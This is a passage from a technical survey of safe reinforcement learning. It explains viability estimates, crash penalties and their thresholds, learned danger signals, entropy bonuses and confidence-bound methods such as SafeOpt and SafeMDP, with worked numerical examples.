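6. Update the Gaussian process with the new record.

Suppose a ship with four thrust settings has these estimates in its current state, with γ_opt = 0.6, γ_caut = 0.8 and a margin of 0.05.

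| Thrust | Estimate | Standard deviation | Chance of being above 0 | Chance of being above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 31% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 66% | 46% |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 93% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.08 | more than 99% | 99% |

The cautious set contains thrusts 0.3 and 0.4. The agent uses 0.3 because it is less certain about that thrust and so learns more from trying it. The optimistic set also contains 0.2, which the agent will not try yet but counts as viable when it scores any pair that leads to this state. If each setting stands for a band of thrust 0.1 wide, the agent scores such a pair at 0.3. Counting only the cautious set would lower that score to 0.2, which would make the pair look less safe and in turn lower the scores of pairs further back.

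The cautious set resembles the certified regions that other methods expand with confidence bounds, but it does not guarantee safety before the estimate converges, because its probabilities come from a model fitted to the agent's own guesses. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the practical algorithm also loses the guarantee of convergence. The convergence proof requires unlimited random sampling of every state-action pair, which the cautious set is designed to prevent.

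Outdated records can also distort the estimate. Suppose the ship tried (3, 1), landed in state 4, believed all three actions there to be viable, and recorded 3. Later it learns that state 4 is hopeless, tries (3, 1) again and records 0. The Gaussian process treats the 3 and the 0 as two noisy readings of one quantity, so its estimate settles near 1.5. Two more tries, each ending in a crash, lower the average to 1 and then 0.75. Heim and colleagues say that the algorithm needs a principled way to keep only informative samples. Storing the transition and recomputing its value whenever the estimates change would also help, much as Castellano and colleagues relabel their stored data.

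### Finding an edge without crossing it

A graded measure is useful because it can shrink before it reaches 0. In the continuous spaceship, s measures how far the ship has sunk. If the ship holds each thrust for one second, the viable range of thrust is 0.50 wide at s = 0.2, 0.36 at s = 0.3, 0.22 at s = 0.4 and 0.09 at s = 0.5. A straight line through the last three values reaches 0 between 0.56 and 0.57, which is where the kernel ends. An agent with good estimates at those three positions could therefore locate the edge without sinking past it.

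If there is a flat roof at s = 0.4 that the ship must not touch, the viable range is 0.39 wide at s = 0.2 and 0.25 at s = 0.3. Just above the roof it is still 0.11, because any thrust from 0.39 to 0.5 keeps the ship off. At the roof it drops straight to 0. The same straight-line reasoning would put the edge at about s = 0.48, so the agent would still expect room below when the ship hit the roof. In open air the measure shrinks because the ship is running out of thrust, but above a roof the ship has thrust to spare until it crashes, so the measure gives no proper warning.

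A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel extrapolates in a similar way, but with curves. This explains the repeated failures along the abrupt edge in the model of running. The edge arose because the simulation returned failures for physically impossible combinations of height and leg angle, such as those that start with the foot underground.

Some systems give graded measurements only when an attempt succeeds. In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) worked with a four-legged robot that was learning to jump. A successful jump returned measurements of height and current, but a failed one showed only that it had failed. With an ordinary Gaussian process, the designer would have to invent a value for each failed jump. They instead assume only that the value lies beyond a threshold, which they also estimate from the data. The robot learned to jump considerably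 higher than it did with manual tuning. However, the method chooses settings for a whole jump and doesn't track how safe the robot is from one state to the next.

### The two experiments

Heim and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulations of the continuous spaceship and the running model. They deliberately gave the spaceship a bad starting estimate, in which most of the optimistic set lay outside the true viable set and the cautious set included a large region of unviable pairs. They set the thresholds low at first to encourage exploration, then raised them a little with every step. After 250 samples, the estimate had nearly converged to the truth, and 8 per cent of the samples had ended in failure.

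Once per stride, at the top of its flight, the running model chooses the angle at which its leg will land. It fails if it falls or reverses direction. This time the starting estimate was cautious and centred on a gait known to work. To imitate a designer with an inaccurate model, Heim and colleagues took the kernel of the Gaussian process from simulations in which the spring was 20 per cent too soft. After 500 samples the agent had found nearly the whole viable set while staying cautious. It had failed about 40 times, again a rate of 8 per cent.

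The spaceship result is the more impressive of the two, because the agent recovered from a mostly wrong starting estimate. But both systems have only one state variable and one action variable. Heim and colleagues could also compute the true answer by brute force, which they say made it easy to choose reasonable settings for the Gaussian process. They give no failure rate for an agent acting at random on the same systems, so it is hard to tell how many failures the cautious set prevented.

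Failing once every 12 or 13 steps is tolerable only for a sturdy machine. In *Viability in State-Action Space*, Heim (2019) accepts this and argues that robots should be built to survive a few falls without hurting anyone and to reset quickly, because guaranteeing safety would require a perfect model, and no such model exists. Heim also suggests gathering some of the data in a "sandbox" where failures do little damage. A robot that topples slowly is better for learning than one that drops at once, because it can keep collecting useful samples after its fall has become inevitable.

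### Where the estimate has to be right

In both experiments, the agent's only task was to learn the viable set. An agent with a preferred policy needs to be right only about its critical set and the best safe actions, which is much less. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani and colleagues determine exactly which errors such an agent can tolerate.

The preferred policy, called the nominal controller, proposes an action in each state. The agent then takes the closest action allowed by its constraint, a set K of state-action pairs. If K were the true viable set, this would be the best safe action.

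In this setting, a pair (s, a) is critical if s is viable, the pair is unviable, and a is at least as close to the proposed action as the best safe action is. For example, the continuous spaceship at s = 0.4 needs a thrust of at least 0.28 to stay viable. If the controller proposes 0.20, the best safe thrust is 0.28, which is 0.08 away, so the critical thrusts run from 0.12 up to but not including 0.28. Thrusts below 0.12 are also unviable, but a constraint can allow them without harm because the agent will always prefer 0.28.

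Suppose K is closed (it includes its boundary, so a closest allowed action exists) and contains the best safe action in every viable state. Then, by Theorem 6 of the paper, the agent behaves in every viable state as it would under the true viable set if and only if K contains no critical pair.

To prove this, suppose first that K contains no critical pair. The best safe action is in K, so the agent's pick is at least as close to the proposal. An unsafe pick would then be critical, which is impossible, so the pick is safe. No safe action is closer than the best one, so the pick is a best safe action. Now suppose that K contains a critical pair. Its action is at least as close to the proposal as the best safe action, so the agent will either prefer it or be indifferent between the two. Either way, the agent's behaviour is no longer what the true viable set would give.

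A constraint can thus exclude most of the safe pairs and allow many unsafe ones, and still be good enough. This also suggests a simple way to explore, which Massiani and colleagues call greedy exploration. The agent follows the nominal controller as closely as the current constraint allows. If the constraint wrongly allows a critical pair, the agent tries that pair or another critical one, and keeps returning until it has learned to exclude them. It uses no samples on mistakes that don't affect its behaviour, but it learns which critical pairs to exclude by trying them.

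Greedy exploration is less good at finding the best safe action when the constraint has wrongly excluded it. The theorem assumes that K contains this action. If K excludes it, the agent takes the next-closest allowed action without failing, so no failure exposes the mistake. In practice, the Gaussian process has to correct the mistake by raising its estimate for an untried action when similar actions turn out well.

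### A fixed controller and a random one

Massiani and colleagues tested greedy exploration on the spaceship, with thrust now going up to 0.8. They used the Gaussian process from the 2019 algorithm but replaced the rule of trying the most uncertain action. The nominal controller was the affine formula a = 0.7 − 0.3s, which reduces thrust as the ship sinks, when it should increase it. On its own, it would crash the ship from any position beyond about s = 0.6. The ship is viable down to about s = 1.16, so the learned constraint had to prevent crashes from the positions in between.

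The agent started with a cautious constraint and flew 20 episodes of at most ten steps, which gave 196 samples. It crashed four times, the last in episode 15. At the end, its thrust differed from the best safe thrust by 2 per cent of the thrust range on average and by 10 per cent at most. The constraint still excluded 43 per cent of the viable set, so it described the safe actions poorly overall, but it was accurate close to the actions that the controller proposed.

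They then replaced the controller with one that proposes thrusts at random. Because this controller can propose any thrust, every unviable pair that starts from a viable state is critical, and every viable pair could be the best safe action. After 197 samples, the constraint left out only 9 per cent of the viable set. The agent had learned much more of the set than before from almost the same amount of data, because its controller used the whole set. These were single demonstrations on a very small system, and they illustrate the theorem more than they show how much data greedy exploration would save on a real robot.

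### When the task changes

The critical set depends on the controller. If the five-state spaceship, whose best action was full thrust, receives a new task for which coasting is better, (3, 0) and (3, 1) become critical at once, and its experience has not prepared it for them. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes constantly as the agent learns. Massiani and colleagues note that their argument holds for each version of a changing policy taken separately, but they leave open how much more sampling the changes would require. The full safety measure depends only on the dynamics and the failure set, so it does not change with the policy, but learning it requires the agent to explore regions that its present task may never visit.

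Later experiments suggest that the problem is real. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) tests a safety filter, which checks each action and replaces it if it seems unsafe. When the task was transporting objects, 57.8 per cent of runs were safe without a filter. A filter trained beforehand on fixed data cut this to 18.2 per cent, while one that kept adapting to the current controller raised it to 80.2 per cent. When the task was gathering objects, the fixed filter cut the share of safe runs from 45.5 to 27.3 per cent. The paper concludes that a filter has to adapt to both the current controller and the current dynamics, so the change of controller may not explain the whole drop.

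One solution is to keep the controller fixed. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) freezes the task policy before training the filter. It also adds random noise to the policy's actions during training, with a different strength in each episode, so that the filter is trained on a wider variety of proposed actions. In the terms of Massiani and colleagues, the noise makes the fixed controller somewhat more like the random one and enlarges the critical set that the filter has to learn. Another solution is to retrain the filter from scratch in each round of learning, as Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues do in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later paper from the same line of research.

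*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the controller change and preserves the old data. Its safety estimate predicts the least harm that any policy could still achieve after a given action, so the quantity being learned does not depend on the task. The data still depend on the task, because a policy that has become safer no longer visits the boundary of the safe region. A neural network can then forget what it learned there. *FAITH* therefore keeps earlier unsafe and near-boundary transitions in a large store and continues training on them. It recomputes their values from the current estimate, so old crashes remain useful without introducing outdated estimates.

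## Penalties for failure: how large they must be and how to set them while learning

The methods so far estimate safety separately from reward. A simpler and more common approach is to end the run when the agent fails, subtract a penalty from its reward, and let an ordinary learning algorithm find the best policy. The barrier function is the extreme case, with an infinite penalty. Most algorithms need a finite one, which designers have usually found by trial and error. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues work out when a finite penalty has the same effect as forbidding failure.

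Suppose the five-state spaceship receives a reward of 1 for every step on which it coasts and 0 when it fires its engine, with γ = 0.9. In state 3 it can hover at full thrust forever for no reward, or it can coast, receive 1, and crash on the next step. With a crash penalty of p, coasting there is worth 1 − 0.9p. If p is 1, this is 0.1, so the best policy is to coast and crash. If p is above 1.11, the best policy is to hover. Raising the penalty to 1,000 does not change the best policy, because the ship already avoids crashing.

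### Making it worse to leave the kernel than to stay

The value of a state is the highest total reward obtainable from it, here after subtracting penalties. Massiani and colleagues call a value function safe if every policy that is optimal under the penalty avoids failure from every viable state and earns as much as the best policy that obeys the constraint. They prove that a value function is safe whenever

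highest reward for an unviable pair + γ × highest value outside the kernel < lowest reward for a viable pair + γ × lowest value inside the kernel.

The left side is the most the agent could gain by leaving the kernel, and the right side is the least it could get by staying.

A large enough penalty always makes this inequality true, provided that every run from an unviable state fails within some fixed number of steps T. The penalty then reaches every state outside the kernel, discounted by at most γ^T, and can push their values as low as the designer likes. Values inside the kernel cannot fall below what a safe policy earns. So there is a finite threshold, and every penalty above it works. The threshold they derive is

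p* = [R × (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_in] / γ^T.

Here R is the highest reward available in an unviable state, r_out is the highest reward for an unviable pair, r_in is the lowest reward for a viable pair, and V_in is the lowest value inside the kernel.

With γ = 0.9, R = r_out = 1, r_in = V_in = 0 and T = 10, an agent outside the kernel can collect at most 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9¹⁰ = 6.86 before the run ends, and the penalty lowers its return by at least 0.9¹⁰p = 0.349p. The inequality becomes 1 + 0.9 × (6.86 − 0.349p) < 0, which holds when p is above about 23. If failure can take up to 50 steps, discounting can reduce the penalty to 0.005p, and the threshold rises to about 2,150.

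| Discount γ | Threshold, failure within 10 steps | Threshold, failure within 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,095 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.9 | 23 | 2,150 |
| 0.99 | 13 | 68 |

A short-sighted agent therefore needs an enormous penalty if failure comes late. Making the agent more far-sighted usually lowers the threshold, but not always. Suppose that staying safe from the worst viable state earns a reward of −1 on every step, so r_in is −1 and V_in is −1/(1 − γ). With failure within 50 steps, the threshold falls from about 4,300 at γ = 0.9 to 235 at γ = 0.99, then rises to about 1,100 at γ = 0.999. It rises because a very far-sighted agent gives nearly full weight to the endless negative rewards of staying safe, so failure needs a larger penalty to remain the worse option.

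The formula gives a sufficient penalty, which may be larger than necessary. For the spaceship, it gives 3.35, about three times the true threshold of 1.11, because it compares the best conceivable way of failing with the worst way of surviving.

### Penalising failure early

Massiani and colleagues use a robot on a shelf to show that a delayed penalty must be larger. The robot loses reward at a rate of 1 until it reaches the far end and gains reward at a rate of 1 while it falls, so the rewards favour driving off the edge. They discount rewards with a time constant of 1, so a reward one unit of time away counts for 37 per cent of its size. Crossing the shelf takes 5 units. The penalty for hitting the floor has to exceed 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit, and 295 if it takes 5. But if the designer counts crossing the edge as the failure and ends the run there, a penalty of 1 is enough. When one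 unviable state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one.

The threshold also depends on how the designer defines the reward. In another of their examples, a satellite with a small thruster must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, and γ is 0.6. If the reward is 1 for resting at the target height and 0 otherwise, any positive penalty is enough. If the reward is 1 for being near that height at any speed, the satellite can collect reward as it passes through on its way to failure, and the penalty has to be 111. A third version subtracts reward for high speed and for thrust, which lowers the reward in some viable states, and the penalty has to be 136. Adding reward inside the kernel and subtracting it outside never raise the threshold, but the designer needs to know roughly where the kernel is to do this.

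### Reading the kernel off the values

Once the inequality is true, the agent learns the kernel as a by-product of learning its task, because a cut-off on the values separates the viable states from the others. With a penalty of 10, the values of the spaceship's states 1 to 4 are 5.3, 4.7, 0 and −8, so any cut-off above −8 and up to 0 separates the three viable states from state 4.

The simplest version has no task, only a penalty of 1 for failure. Viable states then have value 0 and all other states have negative values, so the cut-off is 0 whatever the dynamics. Task rewards make the right cut-off harder to find. For the satellite penalized for speed and thrust, it had to lie between −4.54 and −4.53. A cut-off of 0 would have kept only part of the kernel, and the satellite might have been unable to stay inside that part.

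Even in the simplest version, the gap in value between viable and unviable states can be tiny. An unviable state that fails after 50 steps has a value of −0.9⁵⁰, or about −0.005, so a small error in the estimate hides the gap. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) points out that a neural network computes a continuous function, while the true function jumps at the boundary, so training pushes the network to rate some unsafe states near the boundary as safe. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a network stores the values, because an error outside the kernel can then change the values inside the kernel.

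### Where the theorem applies

The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and a limit on the time to failure. A system with finitely many states and actions always has such a limit, but many smooth models do not. For instance, if the continuous spaceship starts just below the point where full thrust balances the pull, it sinks very slowly, and its time to crash grows without limit as the starting position approaches that point. Massiani and colleagues reply that such models are least accurate at the boundary. A standard model of walking predicts that a robot bound to fall can take any number of steps first, which real robots and people do not do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) makes the same assumption and gives the example of a car, for which it is enough to predict as far ahead as the time needed to brake to a halt.

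The theorem also requires that the designer tolerate no risk. Massiani and colleagues give a counterexample in which the tolerated risk is above zero. An agent can stay in a safe state and receive no reward, or it can leave, receive a reward of 1 on the next step, and receive the penalty one step later. With a discount factor of 0.1, an agent that leaves with probability θ has an expected reward of 0.1θ and a discounted risk of 0.1θ. If the risk limit is 0.01, the best policy is to leave with probability 0.1.

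Under a penalty p, the agent maximises 0.1θ × (1 − 0.1p) instead. It should always leave if p is below 10 and never leave if p is above 10. At exactly 10 the expression is 0 for every θ, so the intended policy is optimal, but so is leaving every time, at ten times the permitted risk. So no penalty makes the intended policy the only optimal one. This problem is general because the best policy under a risk limit usually has to randomise between a safe action and a risky one. A penalty can make randomising optimal only by making the two actions equally good, and then any mixture of them is optimal. If the permitted risk is zero, the best policy does not need to randomise, so the problem does not arise.

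Random dynamics cause a similar problem. Thomas and colleagues sketch a penalty that would make an agent avoid every action with, say, a 5 per cent risk of failure or more. But the penalty lowers the value of an action with a 4.9 per cent risk almost as much as one with a 5 per cent risk, so it cannot separate them. Their formula divides by qγ^H − 0.05, where q is a lower limit on the chance that a dangerous action leads to failure within H steps. Since q is at most 0.05, the divisor is always negative, and if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no penalty meets their condition.

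### Raising the penalty after failures

An exploring agent cannot compute the threshold, which depends on the kernel, the time to failure and rewards it has not yet seen. It can instead start with a small penalty and raise it after each failure. Suppose the threshold is 2,150 and the agent finds the best policy for each penalty before the penalty changes again. Adding 10 per failure reaches the threshold after 215 failures, while starting at 1 and doubling takes 12. Doubling may overshoot to 4,096, which in theory does no harm.

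Even a penalty large enough to make the best policy avoid failure does not protect an agent that is still learning that policy. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, shows how much a learner's behavior can differ from the best policy. A Q-learning agent crosses a grid on which pits are four steps away and the goal is eight. Students set the reward for falling into a pit to +5. The best policy still goes to the goal, which is worth 6.38 from the start against about 4 for a pit, and it would do so until the pit reward rose above 7.77. Yet in all ten runs, every training episode ended in a pit because the agent found the nearer reward and stopped looking.

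Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a penalty for tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. Their dynamics may be random, and they call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as small as possible. The penalty they propose is

(highest reward − lowest reward) × D / C.

D is the longest average time to finish the task, among policies that eventually finish it. C is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the agent's chance of ending safely, so it measures how much control the agent has over its safety. In a grid where each step gives a reward of −0.1 and the goal gives 1, the rewards differ by 1.1, so with D = 20 and C = 1 (full control) the penalty is 1.1 × 20 = 22. If C is only 0.5, the penalty doubles to 44, because a safer policy then avoids it only half the time and has to gain more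 each time it does.

They describe this as the exact threshold, below which the best policy is always unsafe. That can't be true in general, because an agent one step from the goal and one step from a pool of lava will choose the goal even with no penalty for entering the lava, yet the formula gives a threshold of 1.1. The formula is better read as a cautious estimate that covers the least favourable rewards, like the one in *Safe Value Functions*.

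Estimating D and C from experience is hard, so the practical algorithm uses the agent's value estimates instead. It records the highest and lowest values seen so far and sets the penalty to the difference between them. The penalty starts at 0 and can only grow. Each failure lowers the estimated value of the states before it, which widens the range and raises the penalty for the next failure.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this on a lava grid where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Small fixed penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. In a harder simulation, a robot had to reach goals among hazards, and any collision ended the run. Robots trained with three standard methods kept colliding often. The learned penalty made the failure rate much lower, though the robot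 earned less reward. Early training is still not safe, because the penalty is close to zero when the agent knows least, and the agent learns by failing that it needs to be larger.

### Multipliers that rise and fall

If the designer tolerates some risk, the penalty should also be able to fall. Primal-dual methods treat the penalty as a multiplier. After each round of learning, they subtract the risk limit from the measured risk, multiply the difference by a step size, and add the result to the multiplier. If the measured risk is below the limit, the multiplier falls, though never below zero.

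In the counterexample with a risk limit of 0.01, suppose the step size is 10 and the multiplier starts at 0. While the multiplier is below 10, the best policy is to leave every time, with a risk of 0.1, so the multiplier rises by 10 × (0.1 − 0.01) = 0.9 per round. After 12 rounds it reaches 10.8. The agent now always stays, its risk is 0, and the multiplier falls by 0.1 per round until it is back below 10, when the agent leaves again. In the long run the agent leaves in one round out of ten, so its average risk equals the limit, but each individual policy is either far over the limit, as the first 12 are, or more cautious than it has to be.

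With a limit of zero, the multiplier never falls, so the method amounts to raising the penalty after failures. Even this setting does not guarantee safety within the length of a training run. One of the three methods that kept colliding in the tests by Nangue Tasse and colleagues used a multiplier with a limit of zero.

### Computing the penalty from a horizon

Thomas and colleagues avoid the wait for failures by assuming more. The designer tells the agent which states count as failures and chooses a horizon H, which should be at least as long as the time to failure. A failed agent then pays an amount C on every step forever, where

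C > (highest reward − lowest reward)/γ^H − highest reward.

For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and H = 10, this gives C = 1.87 per step, or 18.7 in total. The threshold of 23 from *Safe Value Functions* is higher only because it allows for one more step before failure and for a reward in the failed state. The agent recomputes C after every episode from the highest and lowest rewards it has received so far, so the penalty grows when it finds a higher reward.

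The agent also learns a model of the dynamics and tries out policies in short simulated runs, so some of its failures happen only in the model. Thomas and colleagues prove that the agent chooses safe actions if the model predicts a set of possible next states that always contains the true one and the agent values each action by the worst state in that set. The proof covers only states where some action's worst-case value is at least the value of collecting the lowest reward forever. This is the only method in this section with a guarantee that holds during learning, but Thomas and colleagues' program does not meet the conditions. It starts with random actions, before it has a model, and it averages over the model's predictions instead of taking the worst, because taking the worst made the agent too cautious to explore.

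The program still earned at least as much reward as several model-free methods on four simulated walking and running robots, with a fraction of their failures. When the researchers fixed C by hand, a larger value led to fewer failures but slower gains in reward.

### Learned danger signals

A penalty given only at the moment of failure is slow to affect the values of earlier states. A learning agent can also forget it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies this in deep Q-networks, which are Q-learners that estimate values with a neural network trained on a store of recent experience. As the agent gets better at avoiding a catastrophe, examples of it drop out of the store. The network then stops assigning the catastrophe a low value, and the agent drifts back into it. A large penalty does not help once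 no stored example contains it.

Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the agent puts the states within that radius into a danger store, which it never empties, and earlier states into a safe store. It trains the fear model on equal numbers from both. When the agent updates its values, it subtracts the fear model's output for the next state, multiplied by a constant called the fear factor. This gives the agent a penalty before it fails, which is what the robot on the shelf needed.

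The fear radius has to be long enough for the agent to act on the warning. In a task where a cart balances a pole, some agents with a short radius survived for millions of steps, but others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger exactly five moves before the pole fell, which was too late to prevent the fall. Agents with a radius of 20 did far better. In a simpler game, where the agent tries to stand as high as possible on a hill without falling off, all the agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs, while ordinary agents kept dying periodically. Just replaying catastrophes more often did not produce this improvement. Agents with a fear model also earned more reward on three Atari games, but in one of them, *Seaquest*, they lost lives about as often as ordinary agents.

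Lipton and colleagues prove that if the best policy is in danger states at most a fraction ε of the time, the policy learned with a perfect fear model loses at most ε times the fear factor in average reward per step. With ε = 0.01 and the factor of 0.5 they used for Atari, the loss is at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the factor of 40 they used on the hill, it could be as large as 0.4. The theorem does not bound the number of catastrophes, and the fear model cannot learn anything before the first one.

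Fear is also a cruder signal than viability. If the spaceship coasts from state 2 to state 3 and then into the ground, a fear radius of two steps marks both states as dangerous, although both are viable and only the second decision was fatal. The fear model learns which states preceded crashes under the agent's past behaviour, which may have been poor.

Recent work keeps the basic design. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a network to predict whether the system will survive the next H steps and gives more weight to nearer failures. The failures it learns from happen in simulation. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, try to remove the need to fail at all. They show the agent a few short image sequences of danger and penalise it when what it sees resembles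 them. In a simulated street where stepping into the road ended the run without any feedback, the agent learned to stay out of the road. But someone has to know the dangers in advance to supply the examples. By changing the threshold that triggers the penalty, they also produced a range of behaviour that they compare to anxiety disorders.

### What an overlarge penalty does to exploration

Massiani and colleagues advise against very large penalties and expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. A penalty of a billion would be enough in theory, but their theorem describes the exact values, and a learning agent has only estimates. At γ = 0.9 and with rewards of at most 1, no policy can earn more than 10 in total discounted reward. If the penalty is 2,150, an error of 1 per cent of the penalty is 21.5, which is more than twice that maximum.

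Such errors also affect what the agent tries next. A network that has just learned a value of −2,000 for one state will tend to lower its estimates for similar states, including viable ones. The agent then avoids those viable states and never gets the evidence that would correct its estimates. An agent that fails less often under a large penalty may therefore only have stopped exploring. Lipton and colleagues found that training with a large fear factor was more stable when they phased the factor in over many episodes, but this leaves the agent with little deterrent at the start.

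### Rewarding a policy for keeping its options open

Many popular algorithms add an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy varied and helps it explore. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the count of viable actions with a sum of entropy over all future steps, examines what this bonus does when combined with a penalty. For a policy that uses only viable actions, the bonus is small in states that have few of them, so the bonus draws the policy towards states with many viable actions, now and later.

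An entropy bonus also weakens the penalty, so the penalty has to grow with the weight on entropy, α. The best policy under the bonus chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(value/α), which leaves some chance of an unsafe action however large the penalty. Suppose an unsafe action is worth 5 less than the best safe one. At α = 1 the policy takes the unsafe action 0.7 per cent as often as the safe one. At α = 2 it does so 8 per cent as often, and the designer has to double the gap to 10 to get back to 0.7 per cent.

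Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty brings the random policy as close as the designer likes to the best policy under the hard constraint. They also prove that above a finite penalty, the policy's mode, which always takes the most probable action, is completely safe. A designer can therefore train with the random policy and then deploy its mode.

They first tried this on a grid with a cliff along the bottom edge and a target on the far side. As the weight on entropy rose, the most likely path moved up and away from the cliff, which made it safer but longer. When entropy was the only objective, an agent starting on the left headed for the top left corner instead of the target. When they replaced the fence around the cliff with a fixed penalty, a high enough weight on entropy outweighed the penalty, however large it was.

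They also tested the leaning pendulum from the previous section with stronger disturbances, up to its full torque. They added a one-legged hopping robot that had to move forward without falling, with disturbances of up to half its maximum. They trained each robot in simulation 25 times for each weight and then tested the mode. The table gives the average share of test runs without a failure.

| Weight on entropy | Pendulum, disturbed | Hopper, disturbed | Hopper, undisturbed |
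|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 31% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 54% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 95% | 96% |
| 1.0 | 61% | 83% | 89% |

More entropy made both robots more resistant to disturbances up to a point, but results for the hopper varied widely between training runs. At high entropy weights, some hoppers moved forward slowly and others learned to stand still, which is very safe but doesn't accomplish the task. Massiani and colleagues prove that a higher weight never lowers the total entropy of the best policy under the hard constraint, but the evidence that more entropy protects a policy against disturbances comes from these experiments, not from a proof.

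The undisturbed mode is safe only once learning has succeeded. During training the agent acts with the random policy, so it has some chance of taking any unsafe action. A higher weight on entropy raises that chance unless the penalty rises too. The trained robot is sturdier, but it may fall more often during training.

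## Expanding a known safe region with confidence bounds

A penalty that rises after each failure protects the agent only after it has failed, but an agent with a safe starting region and graded safety readings can explore without failing. In the Gaussian process example near the start, a second reading at the home state let the agent certify the neighboring state as safe. Algorithms that repeat this step to expand the safe region differ in how they compute bounds from readings, where they measure next and when they stop.

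### SafeOpt

This line of work begins with SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015. SafeOpt picks a setting, such as the strength of a medical treatment, and receives a noisy score, such as the patient's comfort. It does not move between states. It must find the setting with the highest score without ever trying one whose true score is below a threshold h. The designer supplies at least one safe starting setting and a Lipschitz constant L for the score.

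Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set out how it works. In each round, a Gaussian process gives every setting a lower and an upper bound. SafeOpt certifies a new setting if some setting it has already certified satisfies

lower bound − L × distance to the new setting ≥ h.

SafeOpt then chooses a certified setting to try. A candidate must either be an expander or have a chance of being the best, which requires an upper bound at least as high as every certified setting's lower bound. An expander is a certified setting that would certify something new if it scored as high as its upper bound. SafeOpt tries the candidate with the widest interval. Suppose three certified settings have intervals of 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.45. The third cannot be the best, because the first scores at least 0.5, so it is a candidate only if it is an expander.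 SafeOpt tries the second in either case, because its interval is the widest.

### Getting there and back

SafeOpt can jump from any certified setting to any other, but a rover has to travel through the states in between. Turchetta and colleagues' SafeMDP adapts SafeOpt to Markov decision processes with known, deterministic dynamics. A state joins the safe region only if its worst-case safety reaches the threshold, the agent can step into it from the region, and the agent can get back through states that also reach the threshold. To find the states with a way back, the algorithm starts with the old region, adds every state that reaches the threshold and has an action leading into the current set, and repeats this until it finds no more states to add.

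Checking that the agent can return matters most when it cannot undo its moves. SafeMDP can define safety for moves instead of places, so driving down a slope can be safe even if driving up it is not. Turchetta and colleagues tested this on a map of real Martian terrain, 120 by 70 metres, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the safety threshold at 25 degrees to leave a margin. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater. A version without the return test soon got stuck. A version that ignored the safety threshold drove over the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. A version that ignored expanders and measured the most uncertain safe move made no unsafe moves, but explored only a small part of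 the area.

Turchetta and colleagues also proved that SafeMDP explores safely and completely. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never visits an unsafe state, and after a finite number of measurements it has certified every state that any algorithm could certify by measuring safety to an accuracy of ε. But the theorem needs very wide intervals. They extend √β standard deviations on either side of the estimate, where

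β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ).

B limits how irregular the safety function is, t is the number of measurements, and γ is the most information that t measurements can give about the function. With δ = 0.05, t = 100 and γ as low as 1, the interval extends more than 360 standard deviations each way, so a rover would never leave its starting point. In the Mars test, Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, which gives 1.4 standard deviations. They explain that this aims for safety in each iteration separately instead of over the whole run. The test is therefore evidence that the method works with a much weaker safeguard than the theorem's.

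SafeMDP explores only to expand the safe region. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds a reward that the agent also has to learn. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the safe region and then looks for the best policy inside it. Separating the phases simplifies planning, because the agent can ignore its uncertainty about safety once the region is fixed. But it can also waste a lot of time, since the agent may map a large safe area before collecting any reward.

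Wachi and Sui therefore let the agent stop expanding early. The agent computes the best policy assuming the lowest plausible reward in every certified state and the highest plausible reward in every state it might still certify. If that policy stays inside the certified region, further expansion cannot lead to a better one. For example, the agent can stop expanding if the certified states give a reward of at least 0.6 per step and the others give at most 0.5. They prove that the agent's reward is still guaranteed to be nearly optimal under this rule. A faster variant, which also considers how likely each uncertified state is to turn out safe, is just as safe but loses the reward guarantee.

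### From readings to an interval

All these algorithms rely on Gaussian processes, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of readings. Murali and colleagues keep most of SNO-MDP in their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, but use a simpler estimate. Their rover drives on a grid and receives noisy readings of safety and reward in each cell it visits.

CoLSafe-MDP uses the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which is a weighted average of the readings within a bandwidth (distance) λ. In the tests, every reading within λ has the same weight, so the estimate for a cell is the simple average of those readings. The program stores three running sums for each cell: the weighted readings, the weights κ and the squared weights ν. A new reading changes the sums only for cells within λ, so an update takes the same time however much data the rover has.

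The interval extends on either side of the estimate by

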